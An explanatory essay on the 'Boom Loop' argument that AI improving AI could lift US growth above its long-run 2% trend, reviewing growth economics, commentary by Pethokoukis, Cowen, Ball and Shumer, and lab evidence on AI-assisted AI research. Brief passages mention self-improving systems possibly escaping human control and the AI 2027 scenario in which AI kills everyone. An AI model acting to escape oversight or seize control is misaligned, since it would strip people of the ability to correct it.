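# The "Boom Loop" argument that AI improving AI could break the long-run growth trend

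## The two percent growth trend and why it is hard to break

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it claimed had helped to engineer itself, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, and other pro-growth writers asked whether AI that improves AI could compound innovation and lift the US economy above the two percent growth trend it has followed for more than a century. Pethokoukis named this cycle the Boom Loop. How hard the trend would be to break depends on what has kept the economy on it.

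### Steady growth since 1870

Economists usually track living standards with real GDP per person, which is the inflation-adjusted value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. In the United States, it has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, plotted it on a ratio scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and a line rising 2% a year fits nearly the whole chart. He used historical estimates by Robert Barro and José Ursúa for the years up to 1928 and the government's national accounts after that. Robert Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, found the same 2.0% rate for 1891 to 2007, though he expected much slower growth afterwards. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, reported that GDP per person in 2009 dollars rose nearly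 17-fold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014.

Growth has varied around the trend, averaging 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.50% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82% from 1973 to 1995. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by almost 20% in four years, but the economy was already passing its previous peak by 1939.

Small differences in these rates matter because growth compounds. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2%, about 7 years at 10%, and under 3 years at 30%. Growth of 30% a year is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied the term to growth above that rate in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. At 30% a year, the 17-fold rise that took Americans 144 years would take about 11 years.

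The 2% rate may not be permanent. In the 2015 survey, Jones also looked at Western Europe and the United States together over two millennia. Income per person there grew 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, then 1.24% a year up to 1900, then 1.94% a year up to 2006. Davidson likewise contrasts 150 years of constant growth in the richest countries with 10,000 years in which world growth sped up. Growth has therefore accelerated before, but over generations, and a forecast based on data since 1870 will be very different from one based on data since the year 1.

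### What electricity and computers did to the line

Many major inventions have appeared since 1870. Thomas Edison was beginning his experiments with electric light in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had remade factories and cities. Engines, airplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet followed. Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because firms across the whole economy use them and they prompt further inventions. Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the economist Timothy Taylor, quotes Jones's recent conclusion that apparently none of these inventions changed the long-run US growth rate, not even computers, which became about 100 million times more powerful in half a century.

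The steady 2% trend can be read in two ways. One is that even a huge advance in one technology moves the whole economy only a little. The other, which Jones (2026) calls pessimistic but possible in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that the great inventions kept growth from slowing, each arriving as the gains from earlier ones ran out. On that reading, AI could be enormously important and still do no more than keep growth at 2% for another few decades.

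According to the passage that Taylor quotes, many of the older technologies also automated parts of research, through better instruments and scientific tools. A weak form of the Boom Loop, in which inventions make inventing easier, has therefore been running all along without visibly accelerating growth. Anyone who expects a different result from AI needs to explain how it differs from those earlier tools. The most obvious difference is that AI might replace researchers as well as their tools.

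### Productivity and the Great Downshift

Output per person can rise because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery can raise it by buying a second oven or hiring better-trained bakers. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises if the bakery finds a recipe that gets more bread from the same ovens, bakers and hours. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not account for.

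In the standard formula, output is Y = A × M × K^α × H^(1−α). K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is labor adjusted for skill, and α, a number between zero and one, sets the weight of each. A is the stock of knowledge, and M is everything else that affects how well an economy uses its inputs, such as whether capital and workers end up in the firms that can use them most productively. Total factor productivity (TFP) is A times M. Economists can't observe it directly, so they subtract what capital and labor explain and call the remainder TFP. It is the usual measure of innovation, but a rise in bad regulation would also lower it, even if innovation had not slowed.

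Jones used a variant of this formula to split growth in output per hour in US private business since 1948 into separate contributions. The figures are in percentage points a year and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | Output per hour | From TFP | From capital, education and workforce mix together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
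| 1990–1995 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Pethokoukis calls the halving of productivity growth after 1973 the Great Downshift. In a passage from his book *The Conservative Futurist*, reprinted in *Has the Great Upshift arrived?* (Faster, Please!, 2024), he ranks it with the Great Depression in importance. It began with a recession that ran from November 1973 to March 1975, and Pethokoukis, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), put average productivity growth through 1981 at 1.1% a year. Growth picked up during the computing boom of the late 1990s but slowed again, and labor productivity grew about 1.5% a year between 2007 and early 2024.

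The Great Downshift is compatible with a straight 2% trend line, partly because the two claims concern different quantities. Growth in output per hour in private business slowed much more than growth in GDP per person did. The base period also matters. GDP per person grew 1.93% a year from 1973 to 2007, which is disappointing compared with 1950 to 1973, when growth ran above the long-run trend, but normal compared with the record since 1870. Pethokoukis bases his hope for AI on the comparison with the postwar decades, while economists base their caution on the longer record.

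The table shows that the whole slowdown after 1973 came from TFP, and economists have never agreed on its cause. More recently, Jones found that TFP growth in private business fell from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% a year after that. In manufacturing, where statisticians measure output best, it fell from 1.6% to 0.4%.

### Why growth depends on ideas

The theory that ties TFP to research goes back to the economist Paul Romer, whose 1990 paper later earned him a Nobel Prize. Romer started from the observation that ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. A million workers who each need a computer need a million computers, but a vaccine only has to be designed once to protect billions of people. Average income therefore depends on the total number of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker. Since people find ideas, long-run growth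 depends on how many people are looking for them.

Romer's model makes this exact. The growth rate of knowledge equals a constant times the number of researchers, S:

growth rate of A = α × S

(Here α measures each researcher's productivity and is unrelated to the α in the output formula.) If S doubles, growth permanently doubles. That prediction failed badly. The number of researchers increased many times over during the twentieth century, but growth did not change.

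In 1995 Jones proposed a repair, in which each new discovery makes the next one harder:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β), with β greater than zero

As A grows, the last term shrinks, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. For growth to hold steady, S has to grow β times as fast as A. If β were 2, research effort would have to grow 4% a year to keep knowledge growing 2% a year. Doubling the research workforce once would make the country permanently richer but raise its growth rate only temporarily. Likewise, a single invention that added a million artificial researchers would not permanently break the 2% trend. Breaking it would require research effort to keep growing faster than it used to, which a loop of AI improving AI might make possible.

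### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the fall in research productivity, which they defined as growth divided by the number of researchers. For the US economy as a whole, they used TFP growth in each decade as the output of research. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property, chiefly research and development (R&D), by the earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They found that this number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The rise in researchers accounts for most of that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than two.

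A national average might mislead, though. If the extra researchers had spread out over ever more products, each product might have had as many researchers as before and progressed just as fast. So the team also went through individual fields where it could count both the effort and the results:

- The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, the pattern known as Moore's Law. Each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
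- For yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell about 5% a year, and it fell at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.
- Among firms listed on the stock market it fell in more than 85% of the sample, by about 10% a year on average.

Bloom and colleagues restated the national figure as a rule of thumb in the version published in 2020, which FAI quotes in an essay on the limits to explosive growth. They wrote that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth in GDP per person constant. Steady growth has therefore depended on a rapid expansion of research.

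The calculation assumes that ideas and output grow in step, which other economists dispute. If output growth is disappointing, the method attributes this to research, whatever the real cause. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether research still yields ideas and whether ideas still yield growth in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which the Census Bureau first issued in 2025. They linked patents to the records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

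On the first question, they found no general decline. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents; by the 2010s, it could expect about 4.8% more. Counts of frequently cited and breakthrough patents rose as well, which suggests that the increase was not just in trivial patents. Among stock-market firms alone, however, simple patent counts per R&D dollar fell, so the result depends heavily on the sample. On the second question, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was if anything strongest in the most recent years. Growth weakened in the part that firms' own patents do not predict.

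Something common to all firms dragged growth down, particularly after 2002. Firms did not get worse at turning their own patents into growth, as the title might imply. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas. They also grant that patents capture only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more and may have become scarcer. In a post on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022), economists traced the fall in US TFP growth, from 1.9% a year in 1951–1969 to 0.8% in 1980–2019, to a declining ability to process ideas. They concluded that more R&D spending would not fix it.

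The disagreement matters a lot for the Boom Loop. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy is short of research effort, and AI that can do research would supply more of it, provided that supply keeps growing. If their critics are right, AI could produce many more ideas and much of the drag on growth would remain. The evidence does not settle the disagreement, because patents are a patchy measure of ideas and TFP is an even rougher one.

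The 2% trend has depended mostly on sources of growth that can't last. Jones estimated that only about 0.3 points of the 2% since the 1950s came from population growth, the one source his theory allows to continue indefinitely. Rising research intensity supplied 0.7 points and better education 0.5, and neither can rise forever. Investment in intellectual property has climbed from around 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%, while fertility in rich countries has dropped below the level that keeps populations constant. Without a new source of researchers, growth may well slow.

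### The links of the loop

AI might be that source. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, put the core of the loop in five words: "Better AI begets better AI." To lift national output, though, the process has to get through several more steps, in this order:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
2. AI then improves faster, by enough to outrun the rising difficulty of further improvements.
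3. Better AI speeds up research in other fields, such as medicine, materials and energy.
4. Firms adopt the results and reorganize their work around them.
5. Output grows, and part of the extra income pays for more chips, electricity and AI research, which starts the next round.

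## What Pethokoukis and other pro-growth writers argued

Pethokoukis is more confident in the first steps of this argument than in the last ones. Through most of 2026, he argued that AI was improving fast and that the economy would absorb it slowly. Several other writers made stronger claims about AI than he did but said less about economic growth.

### The argument in four steps

Pethokoukis reserves much of his newsletter for paying subscribers. The clearest free description of the loop is the opening of his May 7, 2026 essay. The list below reconstructs the argument from that opening and other pieces he wrote, and the numbering is not his.

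1. AI systems write code well, and some can already run experiments, debug models and optimize chips with limited human supervision.
2. They turn to AI research itself, and each generation helps to build the next one faster than the last.
3. These gains compound, so AI keeps accelerating even without a great breakthrough.
4. The gains then pass through the last three links of the loop: invention in other fields, adoption by firms, and reinvestment in AI.

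Therefore economic growth rises far above its long-run trend.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about AI, and step 4 is a claim about the economy. Someone could accept the first three and still expect 2% growth if, say, they thought drug trials and building permits would take as long as ever. There is also a gap in the argument about AI, because AI can help build every new generation while progress slows, if improvements get harder to find faster than AI's help increases.

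The argument extends from AI to invention in general through the idea that AI might be an "innovation in the method of invention". Pethokoukis raised this possibility in the May essay, according to Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, a third-party digest of the newsletter. The microscope was one such innovation because it helped people make many other discoveries.

Pethokoukis was writing about reinvestment by February 2025, when he described computing power, abundant energy and entrepreneurial capitalism as a cycle in which each strengthens the others. In June he imagined teams of people and AI designing energy sources that would power the AI that designed the next ones. Wang and Wong, in one of the papers he drew on, modeled AI that learns from human workers. According to Personal Learnings, they projected a loss of 23% of jobs and a 366% rise in productivity. Such a gain would be enough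 for the Boom Loop only if it came quickly, because a nearly fivefold rise in productivity is about 8% growth a year over 20 years but only about 3% over 50.

Pethokoukis defines the Singularity as a period of growth so rapid that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble", while others use the word for the arrival of superhuman AI. By his definition, superhuman AI in an economy growing 3% a year would not be a Singularity. Elsewhere he has suggested much slower growth, writing in January 2025 that AI could potentially double or triple the baseline rate, from 2% to 4% or 6%. In an April 2026 interview with him, Wharton School economist Daniel Rock gave 2% to 4% productivity growth as an optimistic case. Pethokoukis and Tom Davidson discussed growth of 30% or more in a November 2025 interview. Davidson saw even odds that AI would fully automate an AI lab within a decade.

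The lower figures don't require a loop. US output per hour grew about 3% a year in the late 1990s without computers doing the research to develop their successors. In January 2026 Pethokoukis argued that AI was already bringing economic gains without an "intelligence explosion". His example, as Personal Learnings summarizes it, was the freight broker C.H. Robinson, where more than 30 AI agents answered price requests in about 30 seconds and saved 600 hours of labor a day, roughly the work of 75 full-time employees. Such ordinary automation could produce a decade of strong growth. Self-improvement matters mainly for growth well above anything in the US record.

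### Cowen, Ball and Shumer on self-improvement

In *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expected a model to update itself faster after one or two more iterations. He supposed that by the third update within a year, the next might take only a month, which would allow six updates in the latter part of that year. He thought AI could improve as much as five to ten times faster once it did most of the programming, depending on the exact numbers.

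The update schedule alone doesn't establish a fivefold or tenfold increase. If the first three updates took half a year and the next six came monthly, the pace only doubled. Monthly updates are a fivefold increase only if updates used to come every five months, and a tenfold increase only if they came every ten. Otherwise, an increase that large requires each update to bring a larger improvement. Counting releases also treats them all as equal in size. A company whose models gain 12 points a year on a test can release four updates worth three points each or twelve worth one point each, and its customers have the same model in December either way.

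OpenAI soon built the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex into GPT-5.4, a general model for professional work, according to the announcement quoted in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. This made its releases harder to count, because the gap between two coding models isn't really comparable to the gap between a coding model and a general one.

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, offered a better version of the test. Mollick (2026) reasoned that if AI was improving itself even in a limited way, labs should be releasing both models and the products built around them more often. He saw this happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other labs. The comparison helps because a general fashion for frequent releases would presumably have reached every lab. It supports the direction of Cowen's forecast, though not the multiple he predicted, and the two companies may have had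 other reasons to release more often, such as competition with each other.

Cowen also expected AI systems to need human guidance for the foreseeable future, which limits how fast they can improve. OpenAI advertised this kind of guidance in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, which presented the model as a collaborator that people could question and redirect while it worked. If a person must still choose the goal and judge the result in every round of improvement, faster programming shortens only part of the round. Cowen extrapolated the pace at which models improve and did not predict GDP growth from it.

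In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (FAI, 2026), published the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Dean Ball of FAI predicted that the leading American labs would automate large parts of their research and engineering. He expected each lab's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. In the version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he added that these workforces' only objective would be to make themselves smarter.

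Ball treated this as a change in engineering practice that policymakers had to reckon with, which did not require a GDP forecast. By his numbers, a lab would go from 5,000 workers to 200,000, giving it 40 times the research effort if the AI workers were as good as the human ones. In Jones's model of research, that increase would produce only a temporary burst of progress unless effort kept growing. Ball expected the AI workers to become more capable every month, which would keep effort growing. But this would have to continue for years, and his forecast covers only the first year or two.

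Part of his prediction for 2026 has held up well. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog about software and AI tracks the dollar value of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents. It was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the late-summer jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The figures show researchers relying on AI far more heavily. But they measure inputs to research, and a fourfold rise in spending could accompany a much smaller rise in discoveries.

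Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, reached by far the largest audience. He posted "Something Big Is Happening" on his blog on February 9, and it drew more than 80 million views within days of his sharing it on X, according to Losey's *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think* (2026). In Fortune's version, *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided* (2026), Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting.

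His evidence for acceleration included OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". *AI's self-improvement loop means each generation builds the next one faster* summarizes his timeline, which ends with that statement. In that timeline, AI couldn't do arithmetic reliably in 2022, passed the bar exam in 2023 and wrote working software in 2024. By late 2025, some of the best engineers had handed over most of their coding to AI.

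This is good evidence that AI improved quickly, but weak evidence for a loop. Human researchers did most of the work behind the early entries on the timeline, so the rapid progress between 2022 and 2024 can't have come from AI building AI. OpenAI's sentence shows at most that a model contributed to one round of development. To show acceleration, Shumer would need to compare that round with others and find that the AI's contribution shortened it. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) also called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar jobs.

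Shumer wrote about jobs and daily life, and advised readers to start using the best AI tools at once. Kevin Frazier and Neil Chilson accepted his account of what AI could do, but little else. In *Something Big Is Happening in AI* (2026), they rejected the comparison with an epidemic, arguing that people can use AI to get ahead but can do little about an epidemic except wait it out. That attitude is pro-growth, but it is compatible with almost any rate of growth.

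Growth in AI capabilities is easy to confuse with growth in GDP because the same word is used for both. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession that A.I. Progress Is Giving Him Writer's Block* (2026), the columnist Matthew Yglesias described people in AI labs as hoping for exponential growth in model capabilities. He stressed that they would use their models to build the next model, not to sell products. A lab could build several generations of models this way without affecting national output, apart from its own spending. Research with "economics" in its title may also be concerned with capabilities. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, co-wrote "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" with seven economists, and explained that their interest in the subject came from wanting to forecast AI capabilities.

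### Pethokoukis's caution in February

Trying to connect AI to output made Pethokoukis more cautious. On February 6, the day after the Codex release, he published *The pause before the gale* (Faster, Please!, 2026), in which he called a New York Times expert panel's picture of the next five years plausible. In that picture, AI would gradually spread into office software, logistics and medical administration. Productivity would rise mainly in the minority of firms willing to rethink how they worked, while many workers' wages lagged behind. He called this an "Engels' Pause in a minor key", after the decades in early industrial Britain when output per worker rose but wages barely moved.

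He also quoted Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI investment, including its productivity benefits, would add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to US growth in 2026 and 2027. An extra 0.4 points on a 2% trend would shorten the doubling time of output from 35 years to about 29. The bank based part of its optimism on METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can carry out by itself. That measure had been doubling about every seven months, yet the bank's growth estimate hardly changes from 2026 to 2027. The bank estimated that only about 10% of firms regularly used AI in late 2025, and judged that AI's capabilities were growing faster than companies' ability to use them.

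Pethokoukis called this slow period a bridge to something better. Afterward, he expected productivity and wage gains "at 1990s levels and beyond", along with faster drug discovery and AI tutors. Such growth would be excellent by the standards of the past fifty years, but it is a tiny fraction of the growth in the explosive scenarios.

His reply to Shumer, *AI anxiety* (Faster, Please!, 2026), followed on February 11. He granted that AI was powerful and that very capable systems might arrive soon, although he kept in mind the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that human-level AI still needed one or two breakthroughs as big as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Then he turned to economics and named four brakes:

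- Fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI, and large organizations have to spend heavily on reorganizing before they see any gains.
- People may take part of the benefit as leisure.
- As AI makes some services cheaper, spending shifts toward work that still depends on human time, such as health care and education.
- Slow-moving inputs, such as energy infrastructure and regulatory approval, can hold back everything that depends on them.

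Pethokoukis took the point about leisure from the economist Dietrich Vollrath. Richer societies have historically chosen earlier retirement and shorter working weeks. If output per hour grew 4% a year while people cut their hours by 1.5% a year, total output would grow only about 2.5%, though people might be much better off than that figure suggests. This argument is strong against a forecast in which AI makes human workers more productive, but weaker against the full Boom Loop, in which AI supplies more and more of the labor and can keep working when people stop. The limits on energy and approvals would remain in either case.

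On February 22 he responded to the fear of mass unemployment in *The end of work?* (2026). He thought AI would be an unavoidable issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the central one if it automated most office tasks within 18 months or if self-improving systems seemed to be escaping human control. But he dismissed predictions of imminent white-collar ruin, which he called "a dystopian genre unto themselves". He expected politics to react to AI well before AI transformed the economy.

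These February pieces are compatible with the Boom Loop, since growth could still take off after a slow start. But on their account, the timing depends on adoption and physical investment, however quickly AI improves AI.

### The San Francisco and Acela Corridor consensuses

Pethokoukis sorts the wider debate into two camps. He calls one the San Francisco Consensus, a name that comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt wrote that most of the people leading AI development believed that models would keep improving rapidly as developers made them larger, that superintelligence was two to five years away, and that AI able to outperform people at many tasks would bring humanity unprecedented benefits. Pethokoukis uses the name a little more broadly, for anyone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, including people who expect it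 to end badly.

Pethokoukis coined the other name, the Acela Corridor Consensus, after the express train that links Washington, New York and Boston. In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), he described its members as mostly economists at big banks, government institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office, and think tanks including his own, AEI. They regard AI as an important general-purpose technology and the next stage of the computer revolution, but see no strong evidence that it is, or soon will be, a break in history. Pethokoukis said he belonged to this camp "both geographically and intellectually", and that he therefore looked for evidence that it was too cautious.

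Gradualists still expect AI to be worth a lot. According to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis cited a Goldman Sachs estimate in September 2025 that US growth could reach 2.1% to 2.3% a year, compared with 1.8% in official forecasts. At the higher rates, the economy would double in 30 to 33 years instead of 39.

In a December 2025 essay, he advised governments to hope for exceptional growth from AI but plan for a median outcome. He said they should assume that AI will spread slowly, invest in skills, competition and better measurement, and keep the supply of talent open. They should neither count on AI to rescue their budgets nor regulate it in a panic.

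The budget warning is the strongest part of this. In January 2025 Pethokoukis had cited an estimate that half a percentage point of extra productivity growth would cut projected federal debt in 2054 from 166% of GDP to 124%. A government that spent the difference in advance would be in serious trouble if growth turned out to be ordinary, while one that planned on ordinary growth and got a boom would have money to spare. This reasoning doesn't apply to every risk. People insure their houses even though most houses never burn down, and a small chance of very sudden change could likewise justify preparations that make no sense in the median case.

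### From May to August 2026

By May, Pethokoukis was taking AI self-improvement more seriously, writing that both the evidence for it and the bottlenecks were real. According to Personal Learnings, this evidence included coding tests on which AI scores had risen from 2% to nearly perfect in a year, and AI systems that could work alone for more than 12 hours, up from seconds for earlier ones. He also cited a 52-fold rise in an internal Anthropic measure of how much its models sped up training. His example of a bottleneck came from outside AI development. DeepMind's AlphaFold transformed the prediction of protein structures, but drug development remained slow.

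He made the same distinction on June 10, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model set records, and there were further signs of self-improvement, but he also cited research finding that most of AI's gains in writing code disappeared before companies shipped a product. He concluded that organizations' ability to deploy AI had replaced the models' intelligence as the bottleneck. The research gave him evidence from AI itself of a problem he had expected in February based on the history of electricity and the internet.

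In July, Pethokoukis criticized AI 2040, the sequel to a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, in *Superintelligence soon* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote AI 2027, in which a race between the United States and China ends either with AI killing everyone or with a small committee controlling a superintelligence. Pethokoukis argued that the economics of AI 2040 were poor even if one accepted its technological assumptions. Adapting a legal rule about lying witnesses, he proposed that one plainly absurd key premise is reason enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd.

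That rule is too strict. A bad GDP forecast has little bearing on whether AI can do AI research, and fast progress in AI research doesn't guarantee a boom. His objection is stronger against policy recommendations that depend on the growth forecast, and he questioned those too.

A week later, in the essay that defined the two camps, he reviewed recent signs that his own side might be too cautious. He found none of them decisive, but together they suggested to him that AI would keep improving, with considerable upside. In *Is progress possible in an empty world?* (August 2026), he still treated the San Francisco view as only a possibility. He wrote that if its believers were right, people would soon enter territory they had no map for.

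By then he had also begun to take seriously a limit missing from his February list, a deliberate slowdown. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he recapped an essay arguing that fear of self-improving AI might lead to one. He favored continued progress and had long doubted that Washington would do much to delay it, given political polarization, competition with China and AI's potential benefits. A deliberate slowdown would affect the loop at its start, in the labs, before adoption or energy supply could limit it.

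## What AI does in building AI

The Boom Loop begins inside AI labs. The claim that AI is improving itself there can mean that AI helps to build AI, that this help makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be, or that the speedup is self-reinforcing, with each better model speeding up work on the next by more than its predecessor did. By December 2026, AI was clearly helping to build AI. There was fairly good evidence, most of it from one company, that this had made progress faster, but nobody had shown that the speedup was self-reinforcing.

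### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, it described several jobs that Codex, its coding agent, had done during the model's development and launch. The table sorts them by type. Research here means choosing experiments and interpreting the results, engineering means building and repairing the systems that experiments run on, and operations means keeping a finished product running.

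| Job | Kind of work | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Engineering | The research team ran the training and put Codex to work on it |
| Tracking patterns during training and proposing fixes | Research support | Researchers compared the model's behavior with that of earlier models, using applications that Codex built |
| Finding bugs in the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and context | Engineering | Engineers noticed that users were having problems and used Codex to find the causes |
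| Adding and removing computing capacity as traffic changed | Operations | The engineering team managed the launch |
| Analyzing logs from early testing | Research support | A researcher posed the question, and a data scientist worked through the odd results with the model |

The log analysis illustrates how people and the model divided the work. A researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate, among other things, how often it asked for clarification and whether users reacted well or badly. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report. This saved the researcher a tedious job, but the researcher had decided what was worth measuring. Scaling the computing clusters kept the product responsive for customers but did not improve the model. In OpenAI's examples, the model never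 chose a training method or decided what its successor should be able to do.

The claim that the model helped create itself has a basis, since early versions worked on the training of later ones. OpenAI called the combined effect a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but published no estimate of how long the work would have taken without Codex.

Ars Technica was right that such jobs were already ordinary at other software firms. But when an AI lab, unlike a bank, debugs its software faster, it can get its next model sooner, and that model may be better at debugging. Ordinary software skills could therefore be enough to start a loop, provided that software work is what holds AI research back.

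OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, applies a stricter test. OpenAI rates a model "High" for AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer", and it ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. It could not rule out the High level for cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High in that area as a precaution.

OpenAI based the self-improvement rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, which became famous for helping to create itself, on two tests. The first asked the model to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase, and it scored close to its predecessors. The second asked it to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex, the model before it.

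The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the threshold for the High level is very demanding. A lab that could run thousands of copies of a mid-career research engineer would have transformed its workforce. A model well below that level can still contribute a lot by saving the existing engineers hours a day.

### OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI had replaced both tests by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Models were already scoring close to the maximum on the codebase test. The set of 20 problems included some that no model could have solved under the test conditions, which makes the low scores from February somewhat less informative.

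The most realistic of the new tests uses 41 bugs that arose in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In six of the tasks, the model must rediscover misbehavior or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 tasks, but OpenAI still placed the model below its indicative threshold for High.

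In another test, the model has one high-end chip and must train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Its score is the percentage by which it cuts the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that success in such a small setup does not show that a model can design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's largest models.

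The debugging result is probably the more relevant one, because bugs waste researchers' time and expensive computing power. But it covers only part of the job. OpenAI could grade the answers because researchers had already solved the original bugs. In live research, someone first has to work out whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic, the rival lab that makes Claude, has published much more about its own work. According to *When AI builds itself*, a report from its in-house Anthropic Institute, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a share in the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

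The 80% figure alone is not enough to work out the change in productivity. Total code output would be five times higher if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude's code were added to theirs, but unchanged if Claude only replaced code that engineers used to write. The eightfold figure rules out replacement alone, but Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

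Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But without Claude, Anthropic would hardly have had someone spend four years on the problem, so the fixes did not speed up its next model by four years.

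Some outside evidence suggests the same trend at OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed the public code repository for Codex and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. The estimates are rough, and because the repository holds product code, they measure software output rather than discoveries about how to train models.

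Anthropic also tests whether Claude can run experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold figure that Pethokoukis cited in May appears to come from this test. It compares Claude's finished code with the starting code, so the improvement from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview was about 17-fold. Anthropic warned that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warned against reading it as a speedup in real training.

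Claude has also run a research project with little help. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiments used small models, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size ones.

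People have kept their clearest advantage over AI in choosing research problems and directions. To measure this advantage, Anthropic collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

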